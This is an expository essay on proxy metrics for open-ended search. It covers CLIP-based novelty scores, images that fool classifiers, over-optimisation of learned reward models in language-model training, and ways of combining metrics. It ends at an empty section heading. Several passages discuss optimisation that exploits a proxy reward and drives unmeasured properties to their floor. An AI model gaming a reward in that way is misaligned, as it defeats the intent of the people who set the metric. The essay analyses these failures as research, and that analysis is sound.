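Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, turned a learned model into a score that a search can optimise. Their method, ASAL, looks for simulations that keep showing something new. It relies on CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions from the internet, which gives similar embeddings to pictures with similar content. The score takes four steps:

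1. Run the simulation and render its state at successive times as pictures, or frames.
2. Compute the CLIP embedding of each frame.
3. Compare each frame with all earlier frames and record the highest similarity, which belongs to its closest predecessor.
4. Average these highest similarities over the run.

If e(T) is the embedding of the frame at time T, the result is

average over T of [ max over T′ < T of ⟨e(T), e(T′)⟩ ],

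where the angle brackets stand for similarity. ASAL prefers the simulation with the lowest average. This is essentially novelty search with one nearest neighbour, using the simulation's own past as the archive.

A world that freezes or flickers between two states scores poorly, because every later frame is identical to an earlier one. Random static should also score poorly if CLIP, unlike a count of differing cells, places one screen of static close to the next.

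Kumar and colleagues scored every rule in the family of cellular automata that includes the Game of Life. A cell in these grids is alive or dead and has between zero and eight live neighbours, which makes 18 possible situations. A rule determines whether the cell lives in each one, so there are 2^18, or 262,144, rules. The Game of Life, which people had long singled out by eye, came in the top 5%. This is encouraging, but the top 5% contains about 13,100 rules, so the score is more useful for finding a promising region than a particular rule. The highest-scoring rules that the paper displays neither settle down nor dissolve into disorder.

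A family this small limits how extreme the highest-scoring results can be. Kumar and colleagues did not run the same search on neural cellular automata, in which a neural network sets the update rule, because they suspected these were too flexible to yield meaningful structure. They also left out two other kinds of simulation where early trials suggested novelty was hard to sustain. The score therefore worked in a setting where the search had few ways to exploit it.

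The evidence that CLIP improves on raw pixels comes mainly from a related task, assembling a varied set of simulations. Judging by eye, the researchers found that CLIP did slightly better than DINOv2, a network trained on images without captions, and that both did clearly better than comparing pixels. They also plot one rule's path through CLIP's embedding space, which moves further than the path of a rule found by comparing pixels. This plot adds little, since the search had selected the first rule for moving far in that space.

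ASAL can also search for a simulation that matches a written phrase. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (Baid, Erlebach and colleagues, 2025) uses this ability in a system called ASAL++. The system adjusts a simulation until CLIP rates its frames as a good match for a starting phrase, such as "a flower". Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, then generates the next phrase from a video of the result. Baid and colleagues ran eight rounds from each of nine starting phrases, with 2,000 optimisation steps per round. The simulations were in Lenia, a version of the Game of Life with continuous space and time. One variant of ASAL++ optimises only for the newest phrase, and the other for the whole sequence so far.

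The variant that used the whole sequence sometimes got stuck in a local optimum, where small changes bring no improvement even though better states exist elsewhere. In the run that began with "a flower", Gemma proposed the word "fragment" in each of the last four rounds. Because the list of phrases kept growing, each new phrase also had less influence, and successive simulations looked alike. In some runs the pattern died out permanently, leaving an empty world. Gemma's suggestions were also heavily skewed towards biology. For example, it proposed "pulsating bioluminescence" after "a pepperoni pizza".

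Baid and colleagues scored each simulation as one minus the highest similarity to an earlier frame, so higher scores mean more novelty. Scores were about 0.05, and between the first and last rounds the average rose by 0.009 (± 0.004) when only the newest phrase counted and by 0.002 (± 0.004) when all phrases counted. Individual runs in which all phrases counted changed by between −0.020 and +0.018. With only nine starting phrases, these results are weak evidence that the second model made the simulations themselves more open-ended.

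### Images that fool classifiers

An older experiment optimised a learned image score much harder. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved pictures to maximise a classifier's confidence that each one showed a given object. Their main classifier was AlexNet, trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs to recognise 1,000 categories. The search kept the best picture found so far for every category.

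Nguyen and colleagues hoped, with some reason, to get recognisable pictures. They generated one set of images with the same kind of network as Picbreeder, and AlexNet often gave sensible labels to images that Picbreeder's visitors had bred. After 5,000 generations, AlexNet's median confidence in the evolved images was 88.1%, similar to its confidence in real photographs. Yet people could not recognise most of the evolved images. When evolution instead set every pixel separately, the results looked like static. Median confidence reached only 21.6% after 20,000 generations, but AlexNet was still at least 99% confident for 45 categories.

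Their leading explanation is that a classifier learns what separates one category from the others rather than what a complete example looks like. Red stitching on a white background is enough for it to identify a baseball, and orange on blue is enough for a starfish. The classifier can therefore be highly confident that a picture shows a baseball even when the picture is very different from any photograph of one. Many of the evolved pictures repeated a single feature, and removing some of the copies often lowered the classifier's confidence slightly, which suggests that repetition raised the score.

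Nguyen and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to average the confidence of three networks with different designs, a weighted sum with equal weights. After 4,000 generations, the search still found fooling images for 231 categories with an average confidence of at least 90%. Averaging helps only to the extent that the networks make different mistakes, and these networks' mistakes overlapped. A second network that differed from the first only in its random starting point gave the same top label to about 64% of the images evolved against the first. The figure was roughly 20% between two different designs.

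The second remedy was to retrain AlexNet with the fooling images as an extra category. Median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the retrained network also put 45 of 70 genuine Picbreeder images into the new category, although it had not been trained on any like them. It had learned to recognise images from this kind of generator, good or bad. As a metric for an image search, it would have rejected most of the good images along with the worthless ones. Retraining did not help a smaller network that read handwritten digits. After 15 rounds, evolution was still finding unrecognisable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence.

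### Over-optimising a learned reward

A classifier's confidence was never meant to measure quality, but a reward model is trained for that purpose. Even so, the true score eventually fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Under reinforcement learning it followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where R is the gain in true score, d is again the square root of the distance from the starting point, and α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that value, or about 2.7 times. At that point the training has achieved nothing. The best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice its peak.

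Larger language models started with a higher true score and gained less from the optimisation. However, they over-optimised about as much as smaller ones, and their true scores peaked at a similar distance from the starting point. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point raised the proxy score at a given distance but didn't measurably improve the true score.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later tested whether the curve depends on having a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms instead adjust the language model using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The true score was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to a human-written one. The formula for R(d) fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve, so over-optimisation occurred here too. Correcting for answer length did not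 prevent it and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much further optimisation can go when the reward model learns from more data. Their theory combines two limits. Moving K nats from the starting model can raise the average true reward by at most σ√(2K), where σ is the spread of true rewards among answers. And M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the data can do no better than identify the best of those that suit the prompt. The expected best of n draws from a bell curve grows roughly as σ√(2 log n). Together these give

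gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of answers that suit a given prompt. The distance that optimisation may safely cover therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true scores, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. Aouad and colleagues used each proxy to select the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest true score reached as the number of answers increased. This peak grew roughly as √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. By that rule, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the attainable gain by about 40%. The exact form is less certain, because for the smallest proxy √log M explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far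 worse.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to fix a learned metric by collecting more ratings, but it may not apply to Zhang and colleagues' proposal. The theory assumes that someone chooses the comparisons in advance, without knowing which answers will matter. Zhang and colleagues would collect new ratings on the outputs the search reaches, an adaptive approach that Aouad and colleagues leave to future work. Aouad and colleagues also took their true scores from a model, as Gao did, and selected among existing answers without training a language model on the proxy.

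### Vision-language models as Picbreeder's visitors

In Earle and colleagues' reconstruction of Picbreeder, by contrast, the judge model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, takes the place of the visitors and picks the images it prefers. No program maximises a score, and the researchers use metrics only afterwards, to describe the finished archive.

Each session starts with a sample of 100 archived images. The model branches from one of them or starts from scratch, selects parents from 15 images in each of 20 generations, and publishes one image with a title. Other instances of the model rate archived images from 1 to 5, and the ratings influence which images appear in later samples. Earle and colleagues ran each setting with six random seeds, with 2,000 sessions per run. They had first let the model choose when to publish, but it tended to publish immediately, ending the session.

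The system is described as having no explicit objective, but the model was instructed to evolve images that "resemble familiar real-world objects", a target Picbreeder's visitors did not have.

Semantic recall, one of four metrics used to describe each archive, is meant to capture quality. A program finds the archived image that best matches each of 1,824 nouns that might label a photograph, using an embedding shared by images and text, and then combines the results. The paper defines this metric using distances but treats higher values as better, so the published figures are presumably average similarities.

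Visual coverage measures diversity. The program starts with a random image and repeatedly adds the one farthest from those already picked, until it has 100. The score is the smallest radius at which spheres around these 100 images together contain every image in the archive. Semantic coverage applies the same procedure to one-sentence captions that Gemini writes for the images.

Tree balance measures how evenly descendants divide among the branches of the family tree that links each published image to the one it branched from. It is low when most images descend from a few favourites.

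The table gives the average for each setting. By default, the model saw the current generation and the one before it, made every choice itself and had no assigned personality. Each setting below the default changes one of these conditions.

| Setting | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human visitors | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Every decision random | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
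| Default | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Random selection, probability 0.25 | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| Random selection, probability 0.5 | 0.085 | 0.633 | 0.709 | 0.260 |
| Random selection, probability 0.75 | 0.084 | 0.639 | 0.706 | 0.303 |
| Random selection, probability 1 | 0.082 | 0.610 | 0.700 | 0.275 |
| No memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Memory of 10 turns | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
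| Memory of the whole session | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
| 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |
| 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |

Ranked by tree balance alone, the random archive would come first, with a score of 0.540 compared with 0.363 for the human archive. A program that branches from images at random spreads descendants evenly, and tree balance doesn't measure what the images look like. The coverage metrics also don't clearly distinguish the random archive from the default setting. Visual coverage is 0.612 for the random archive and 0.614 for the default, and semantic coverage is 0.692 and 0.696, with both differences within the margin of error.

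The random archive scores clearly below the default one only on recall, at 0.080 against 0.087. That difference is large relative to the standard errors, which are mostly about 0.001, and the human archive scores only 0.089. Recall also measures something close to what the model was asked for, so it may favor the model somewhat. An archive of beautiful abstract patterns would score poorly on it.

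Earle and colleagues also tried semantic fidelity, a small variation on recall that finds the best noun for each image instead of the best image for each noun. They note that a search could easily game this metric by publishing one recognisable picture over and over. In their comparison of memory lengths, the setting with no memory scored best on fidelity, although it was among the worst for recall and coverage. Assigning many personalities lowered fidelity because it reduced repetition.

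### Random choices and memory

Repetition was the most common failure. In the default setting, archives usually contained dozens of trivial variations on one form, such as a fox or a fishbone. Adding another copy of an archived image leaves the radius unchanged, so repetition affects the coverage metrics only because the copies take the place of different images.

To break up the repetition, Earle and colleagues replaced some of the model's selections with random ones. When they did this with a probability of 0.25 at each step, visual coverage rose from 0.614 to 0.638 and semantic coverage from 0.696 to 0.717, while recall stayed level. Higher probabilities brought no clear further gain in coverage. Recall fell to 0.085, then 0.084 and finally 0.082, and the pictures became less sharp. The best of the settings they tried was therefore 0.25.

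Even when every selection was random, the model decided which archived image to branch from and how to rate images. A few recognisable forms survived. Tree balance rose only slightly in most settings, which means the model kept returning to the same few ancestors even when their descendants looked more varied.

Without memory of previous turns, the model often published the same image repeatedly, and visual coverage was only 0.527. Seeing one previous turn raised coverage to 0.614. With ten turns, coverage fell to 0.512 and recall was no better than in the random archive. Several ten-turn runs filled up with nearly photographic images of soda cans seen from above. Earle and colleagues suspect that a long record of its own choices led the model to keep confirming them.

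With the whole session in memory, coverage recovered almost to the default level. This setting also added an instruction to avoid redundant images and explain how each publication differed from its closest match in the archive, so it is unclear how much of the recovery came from the memory and how much from the instruction.

The choice of model also mattered. Gemini 3 Pro had lower recall than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro and often filled its archives with mushroom shapes. Smaller Gemini models drifted towards fine-grained noise, and two open Qwen models produced almost nothing else.

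### A thousand personalities

Real visitors differ in taste, so Earle and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 short personality traits and put one at the start of each session's instructions. Some were attitudes, such as acting like a bored teenager, and others were preferences, such as liking images that evoke the smell of campfire smoke.

Ten personalities helped little, because each tended to stay in its own small region of the archive. One that sought the dry red of terracotta produced many nearly identical plain red squares. With 100 personalities, recall matched the human archive and both coverage scores rose. With 1,000, semantic coverage reached 0.734, slightly above the human 0.730. The standard error was 0.013, so the two scores are tied at most, but someone who looked only at this metric could conclude that the system had caught up with people.

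In these archives, 10–20% of the images (200 to 400 out of 2,000) were uninterpretable, mostly grey patterns of fine detail that rarely appeared in any other setting. The coverage metric uses only 100 representatives, so these patterns could have supplied all of them. A high score requires only that the captions differ from one another, and a pattern that shows nothing in particular can receive almost any caption.

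Earle and colleagues compare these patterns to the fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved. If they are right, this is a recent case of the same failure, although no program was maximising the model's confidence. When a trait is abstract, the model may accept a vague pattern as a match, and later sessions with other traits can then branch from that pattern. Earle and colleagues suggest captioning each image several times to see whether the descriptions agree, but have not yet done this.

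The researchers also compared the ancestry of two similar pictures of a car. The human lineage went from a face to an eye to a frog to the car, while the model's went from an abstract bird through a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament. One pair is weak evidence that people take bolder steps, but none of the four metrics would measure such a difference. The overall judgement that the human archive is better also depends on the researchers' own view of the pictures, and they recommend studies in which people rate the archives.

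Comparing the archives on all the scores together would not have removed the bad ones. If the average scores are taken at face value, four settings are Pareto-optimal: human visitors, 100 personalities, 1,000 personalities and entirely random choice. The random archive is Pareto-optimal only because of its tree balance score.

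## How a weighted sum selects among outputs

Pareto-optimality is a weak filter. An output that beats all others on even one metric is always Pareto-optimal, so the filter keeps noise if it scores highest on novelty and a template if it scores highest on polish. Adding metrics makes the filter weaker. Among 1,000 outputs with random, unrelated scores, about 7 are Pareto-optimal on average with two metrics and about 29 with three. A search that has to choose among these outputs needs another rule, usually a weighted sum.

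### Three outputs and one weight

Suppose a search has three outputs and scores each from 0 to 1 for novelty and for quality. Output A is noise, with novelty 1 and quality 0. Output B is a familiar template, with novelty 0 and quality 1. Output C scores 0.45 on both. All three are Pareto-optimal, since none of them matches another on both metrics. If novelty has weight w and quality has weight 1 − w, the weighted sums are

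A: w, B: 1 − w, C: 0.45w + 0.45(1 − w) = 0.45.

Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so C never wins. At w = 0.49 the search returns the template, and at w = 0.51 it returns the noise. Raising the weight on novelty to get rid of templates therefore replaces them with noise, without selecting C at any weight in between.

If C scored 0.6 on both metrics, it would win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. In general, an output that scores c on both beats A and B when w is between 1 − c and c. At c = 0.51, that range is only 0.02 wide.

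On a plot with novelty on the horizontal axis and quality on the vertical axis, all profiles with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. The output with the highest sum is the last one this line touches as it moves away from the origin. The line from A to B passes through (0.5, 0.5). At (0.45, 0.45), C is on the origin side of that line, so whatever the moving line's slope, it passes C before it passes at least one of A and B. At (0.6, 0.6), C would lie beyond the line from A to B and could be the last output touched.

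The same holds for any number of outputs. The profiles of the Pareto-optimal outputs form the Pareto front. If a rubber band is stretched around all the profiles, a weighted sum can select only the outputs on the front whose profiles touch the band. No choice of weights can select an output in a dent, even when it is the compromise a person would want. *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) gives the geometrical argument for this limit, which was already well known among engineers.

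Judging a program by the average scores of its outputs also favors a mixture of noise and templates over a program that always returns C. A program that returned A half the time and B half the time would have an average novelty of 0.5 and an average quality of 0.5, both higher than C's.

Whether an output sits in a dent also depends on the scale of the metrics. Replacing every score with its square root leaves A and B where they are but moves C to (0.67, 0.67), so the weighted sum now selects C for w between 0.33 and 0.67. If the scores are squared instead, no weight selects C, even the version that scored 0.6. Both changes preserve the order of the scores on every metric, so the same outputs remain Pareto-optimal.

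### Uneven steps along the front

Even when the front is convex, it is hard to choose weights that produce a particular trade-off. Das and Dennis explain that each choice of weights corresponds to a slope, and the search stops where the front has that slope. Evenly spaced weights therefore give evenly spaced points on the front only if its slope changes at the right rate.

Consider a smooth front on which novelty x ranges from 0 to 1 and the best available quality at each x is 1 − x². If the weighted sum gives novelty a weight of w and quality a weight of 1 − w, it is highest at x = w/(2(1 − w)) for w up to 2/3, and at x = 1 for any larger w.

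| Weight on novelty | Novelty selected | Quality selected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Going from 0.1 to 0.2 raises novelty by 0.07, while going from 0.5 to 0.6 raises it by 0.25. Every weight above two thirds gives the same result, the most novel output with no quality at all. A person who tried ten evenly spaced weights would get several near-copies of the template, several copies of the noise and only a few outputs in between. (Keeping an archive of the best output of each kind avoids having to pick one point on the front.)

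### Multiplying the scores or taking the smallest

Two other simple rules select C from the three outputs. One ranks outputs by the product of novelty and quality, which is 0 for A and B and about 0.20 for C. The other ranks them by the lower of the two scores, which is 0 for A and B and 0.45 for C. Multiplying the scores by positive weights doesn't change the winner here, because a score of zero stays zero.

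When scores are multiplied together, multiplying novelty by 3 triples the result for every output and leaves the ranking unchanged. To make novelty count for more, one has to raise it to a higher power. The United Nations uses equal powers in its Human Development Index, which since 2010 has been the cube root of the product of a health score, an education score and an income score. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) explains that the index was previously a weighted average, and that the change was meant to make a high score in one area compensate less for a low score in another.

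Choosing the output whose smallest weighted score is largest can reverse the intended effect of a weight. Suppose D scores 0.8 for novelty and 0.3 for quality, E scores 0.3 and 0.8, and the weights are 0.7 for novelty and 0.3 for quality. D's weighted scores are 0.56 and 0.09, and E's are 0.21 and 0.24. The rule picks E, the less novel output, because its smallest score is 0.21 and D's is 0.09. With these weights, low novelty reduces an output's smallest score less than low quality does. Weighting each output's shortfall from a perfect score, and choosing the output whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest, fixes this and picks D. However, this version picks C over A and B only when w is between about 0.35 and 0.65, so an extreme weight can still lead to an extreme output.

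Under both rules, a single low score can rule out an output. With three metrics, an output that scores 0.95, 0.9 and 0 loses under either rule to one that scores 0.1 on all three. This is reasonable if the third metric is a reliable test for static, but harmful if the zero is a mistake. Suppose each of ten metrics independently gives a wrong zero to 5% of good outputs. About 40% of good outputs would then get at least one wrong zero and be rejected, whereas in an equally weighted sum each wrong zero lowers an output's score by at most a tenth of the maximum total. The product is also very sensitive to small errors in scores near zero, since a change from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles it, just as a change from 0.45 to 0.9 does.

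Ranking outputs by their lowest score ignores their other scores, so (0.45, 0.45) and (0.45, 1) tie. A common fix is to add a very small multiple of the ordinary sum to break such ties.

None of these rules establishes whether C should be selected. A picture with a template on its left half and static on its right might well score 0.45 for both novelty and quality. The product and the minimum favour balanced scores, but balanced scores don't guarantee a good output.

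### How much a weighted sum missed in path planning

Useful compromises lie in a dent more often in some problems than in others. In *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search*, Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues (2026) measured this for a robot choosing a route through a cluttered building. Each route had one cost for its length and another for passing close to obstacles. A second test added a cost for crossing risky zones. Lower costs are better, so the counterpart of the smallest-score rule is to minimise the largest weighted cost, which they call the weighted maximum. With the right weights, this rule can reach any Pareto-optimal route.

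Each rule ran 2,000 times on a map of 500 points, with weights drawn at random. The count for each rule is the number of different Pareto-optimal routes it found. Coverage is the share of the space of possible cost combinations that at least one of these routes equals or improves on.

| Rule | Coverage, two costs | Routes, two costs | Coverage, three costs | Routes, three costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
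| Weighted sum | 0.68 | 15 | 0.77 | 37 |
| Weighted maximum, exact | 0.77 | 69 | 0.79 | 74 |
| Weighted maximum, beam search | 0.77 | 65 | 0.79 | 73 |

With two costs, the weighted sum found fewer than a quarter as many routes as the exact weighted maximum. It missed all the balanced compromises, which were the routes that pass between the obstacles. With three costs, it found half as many, but coverage differed by only 0.02, so most of the missing routes were close to ones it had found. These results come from one map, and a collection of images or stories could have a front with deeper dents or none.

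Finding the best route takes much longer with the weighted maximum than with the weighted sum. A program can quickly find the route with the lowest weighted sum because a route's sum is the total for its segments. The weighted maximum doesn't add up in this way, and finding the route that minimizes it is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in all cases. For a robot arm in a simulated kitchen, the exact method took 1,048 seconds on average, while the approximate method that Kalavadia and colleagues propose took 2.7 seconds and gave results about 1% worse. The difficulty arises only when a program builds an output from parts. Ranking a finished list by its smallest scores is no slower than ranking it by sums.

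Kalavadia and colleagues also prove that, with n costs, the largest weighted cost of the route the sum selects is at most n times the lowest achievable, so at most double with two costs. This guarantee does not extend to scores that a search tries to maximise. Among A, B and C, the weighted sum always selects an output whose smallest score is 0, although C's smallest score is 0.45.

### Stated and effective weights

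A metric with a weight of 0.5 rarely counts for half in practice, because a metric can influence a choice only to the extent that its scores differ between outputs. Suppose quality and novelty both have a weight of 0.5, but quality scores typically vary by 0.02 and novelty scores by 0.2. A typical difference in quality then moves the sum by 0.01, while a typical difference in novelty moves it by 0.1. The effective weight of novelty, meaning its actual influence on the ranking, is therefore ten times that of quality.

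Adding metrics together can be misleading even when they share a scale. Earle and colleagues scored the archives in their Picbreeder reconstruction on four metrics, each between 0 and 1. If the four scores were added, the human archive would get 1.863 and the archive made by entirely random decisions would get 1.924. Recall varies by only 0.010 across the 13 settings, while tree balance varies by 0.305. Tree balance, on which the random archive came first, therefore largely determines the total.

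Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a university dean who averages each staff member's scores for publications, teaching and administration. If the publication scores have a variance of 7, the others have a variance of 1 and all three are uncorrelated, then publications account for seven ninths of the variance in the average, and teaching and administration for one ninth each. (The paper prints 1.6% instead of 11% for each of the last two, which must be a slip, as the three shares have to add up to one.) *AeSlides* (2026) found a similar effect in a language model trained to lay out slides, where one reward dominated when its standard deviation was roughly three times that of the others.

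The usual remedy is to normalise the metrics before adding them. Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest score on a metric and divides by the range, so every metric runs from 0 to 1. This equalises the ranges but not how widely the scores are spread within them. If one of 100 outputs scores 50 and the rest score between 0 and 1, scaling puts the rest between 0 and 0.02, and the metric hardly distinguishes them.

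Standardising subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which equalises the spreads. On the 13 Picbreeder settings, it moves the random archive from third place to sixth and puts the human archive second. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) equivalently sets each reward's weight to one divided by its standard deviation, then doubles the weight of the most important reward. *Two is better than one* (2026) trains a language model with each reward standardised within a group of responses to the same prompt, because one of its two rewards otherwise outweighed the other about tenfold.

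Paruolo and colleagues point out that standardising works less well when a few scores are extreme, and that it makes results from different occasions hard to compare. The second problem is serious for a long search because the mean and standard deviation change as the search finds new outputs, so the same image can get a different total in the hundredth generation than in the first. Also, when outputs barely differ on a metric, dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns measurement error into large differences in the total.

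### Correlated metrics and double counting

Equal spreads do not guarantee equal influence either. Suppose the dean standardises all three scores, but teaching and administration scores have a correlation of 0.7 and neither is correlated with publications. Teaching and administration then each share 66% of their variance with the average, compared with 23% for publications. By this measure, teaching counts almost three times as much as publishing, although the formula gives them the same weight.

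For standardised metrics with weights w1 to wK, the variance of the sum is

Σ wi² + Σ wi wj rij,

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different metrics and rij is their correlation. The second term is the part that the stated weights don't reveal. Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, use this formula to show that standardised, equally weighted metrics contribute unequally whenever some are more correlated with the rest than others.

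Measuring the same property twice can change which output wins. With equal weights, the version of C that scores 0.6 on both metrics wins with 0.6, against 0.5 for A and B. Adding a second novelty metric that gives nearly the same scores as the first, and weighting all three metrics equally, gives novelty a combined weight of two thirds. The noise then wins with 0.67, against 0.6 for C. This could easily happen in an image search that scores both how much an image's pixels differ from those of earlier images and how much its embedding differs from theirs.

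When all the metrics are strongly correlated, the weights hardly matter. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the four indicators had correlations between 0.70 and 0.81. School enrolment had a weight of 11% and income a weight of 33%, yet Paruolo and colleagues estimate that holding enrolment fixed would have cut the variance of the index by 81% on average, and holding income fixed by 84%. They call weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic". In a search, however, optimisation may lead to outputs where the metrics are no longer strongly correlated, and the weights then matter.

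Beauducel and Kock propose a correction that multiplies the chosen weights by the inverse of the correlation matrix. The resulting sum correlates with each metric in proportion to that metric's chosen weight. In the dean's case, publications keep a weight of 1 while teaching and administration drop to 0.59 each.

The correction can make a weight negative. If two metrics have a correlation of 0.8 and the first should count twice as much as the second, the corrected weights are in the ratio 2 to −1. The total still correlates positively with the second metric across the outputs that supplied the correlation, which is enough if the total is only used to describe those outputs. But a search that maximises the total can raise it by lowering the second metric. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and Meribe, 2026) reports this effect with a related correction in language-model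 training, where a mathematics task had two nearly identical rewards and training drove down the one with the smaller weight.

Overlap between metrics is sometimes worth keeping. If two unreliable measurements of quality have independent errors, using both is better than using one, and their correlation is a sign that both measure something real. But a correlation matrix can't show whether two metrics agree because they measure the same useful property or because they share a flaw.

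### Properties that no metric measures

All these adjustments redistribute influence among metrics already chosen. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens to the properties left out. In the model, the state of the world has L attributes, and a person values an increase in any of them, but the machine maximises a proxy that depends on only some. A resource constraint limits how high the attributes can go together, and each attribute has a lower bound.

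Their first theorem covers any continuous proxy that increases with every attribute it includes. If maximising such a proxy leads to a stable end state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lower bound. The proof is that otherwise the machine could lower an omitted attribute a little, use the freed resource to raise an included one, and get a higher proxy score, so the optimisation would not have ended.

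A weighted sum satisfies the condition if all its weights are positive, and a product does if all the scores are positive. The minimum doesn't quite satisfy it, because raising a score that isn't the smallest doesn't change the minimum. The machine can still make the same exchange by spreading the freed resource over all the included attributes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The person values the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best state has all four at 5, for a total of 20. Maximizing a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement, with equal weights, gives about 7.1 for each and zero for diversity and well-being, for a total of 14.1. Changing the weights only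 moves resources between the two attributes in the proxy, so giving revenue nine times the weight of engagement results in 9.9 for revenue, 1.1 for engagement and still zero for the other two, for a total of 11.0.

The first theorem doesn't show that the end state is bad overall, since the omitted attributes might not matter much. The second theorem shows that optimisation eventually pushes the person's total utility below any given level if two conditions hold. Some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and moving the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second condition holds, for example, if each attribute brings diminishing returns as it grows and the resources needed to raise it don't shrink towards zero.

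These assumptions matter when applying the result to open-ended search. An omitted property gets worse only if it competes with the measured ones. A short story has a limited number of words, so a search that scores surprising events but not coherence may well use them for surprises. Correct spelling takes no extra words, so it could persist without a metric. Some properties also can't fall very far. For instance, Picbreeder's networks tend to produce symmetry, so many of their images would keep some symmetry whatever the search rewarded.

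The theorems also assume that the proxy is fixed and that optimisation runs to completion. In the recommendation example, total utility rises at first and later falls below its starting level, whichever two attributes the proxy includes. Stopping early would avoid the loss if someone could tell when to stop.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two ways to handle attributes that the proxy omits. One is to keep those attributes unchanged while the machine improves the others, which is difficult if nobody has listed them. The other is to revise the proxy regularly so that it always includes the attributes that currently bring the person the most utility for the resources they use. They prove that this helps as long as the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person revises the proxy. The person can leave some attributes unmeasured at any given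 time, but must notice which neglected one has become the most valuable and find a way to measure it.

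## Combined metrics in evolutionary search

Researchers who evolve pictures automatically have often added a metric to their proxy after seeing what the earlier metrics produced. Their experiments show which failures a combination of metrics removes and which remain.

### Symmetry, liveliness and contrast

Den Heijer (2012), in *Evolving Art using Measures for Symmetry, Compositional Balance and Liveliness*, evolved images from mathematical expressions without a person choosing among them. His symmetry metric is the share of pixels whose intensity differs from that of their mirror image across the vertical midline by less than 5% of the full range. A blank image gets the maximum score of 1, so he expected symmetry alone to produce monotonous images. He therefore multiplied the symmetry score by "liveliness", the entropy of the pixel intensities, which is zero for a blank image.

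Multiplying liveliness by symmetry rules out blank images, but degenerate images can still reach the maximum score. With 256 intensity levels, liveliness has a maximum of 8 bits. Ordinary static comes close to 8, but only about 10% of its facing pixels match, so its product is about 0.8. Static whose right half mirrors its left half gets the full 8. The search didn't converge on mirrored static, probably because short expressions produce smooth patterns much more readily. Den Heijer kept 250 images over ten runs and found them varied and almost perfectly symmetrical.

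He also tried a symmetry target of 0.8, using a bell-shaped function that cuts the score of a perfectly symmetrical image to 0.61. The results looked symmetrical at a glance but not in detail. He picked 0.8 by trial and did not check it with other people.

A looser metric, compositional balance, compares 12 colour statistics, such as average hue and the spread of intensities, between the left and right halves of an image. Many of the images evolved with it were symmetrical. A symmetrical image is automatically balanced, and den Heijer suspected that such images were easier for his program to evolve than balanced but asymmetrical ones. Static should also score well, because its two halves have nearly identical statistics and its liveliness is close to the maximum.

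Multiplying metrics fixes the trade-off between them in advance. In *Evolving Art Using Multiple Aesthetic Measures*, den Heijer and Eiben (2011) instead treated two metrics as separate objectives. They tried each pair from a set of three aesthetic measures and compared the images with those from single-measure runs. Den Heijer later wrote that some pairs worked very well and others were disappointing, and he recommended combining measures that concern different aspects of an image.

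Den Heijer followed this advice in 2012 by combining contrast, liveliness and symmetry. The search algorithm, NSGA-II, ranks Pareto-optimal outputs highest and uses a measure of crowding to keep them varied. Contrast alone had earlier produced very dark images with large black areas. Liveliness counteracts this because an image with only black and white pixels has at most 1 bit of entropy out of a possible 8. With all three metrics, the images were lighter and almost all were symmetrical in at least two directions. Some resembled Islamic tiling. Den Heijer judged a portfolio of the images by eye, so the evidence shows that the combination can produce attractive images but not how often it does.

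### Six image metrics and their products

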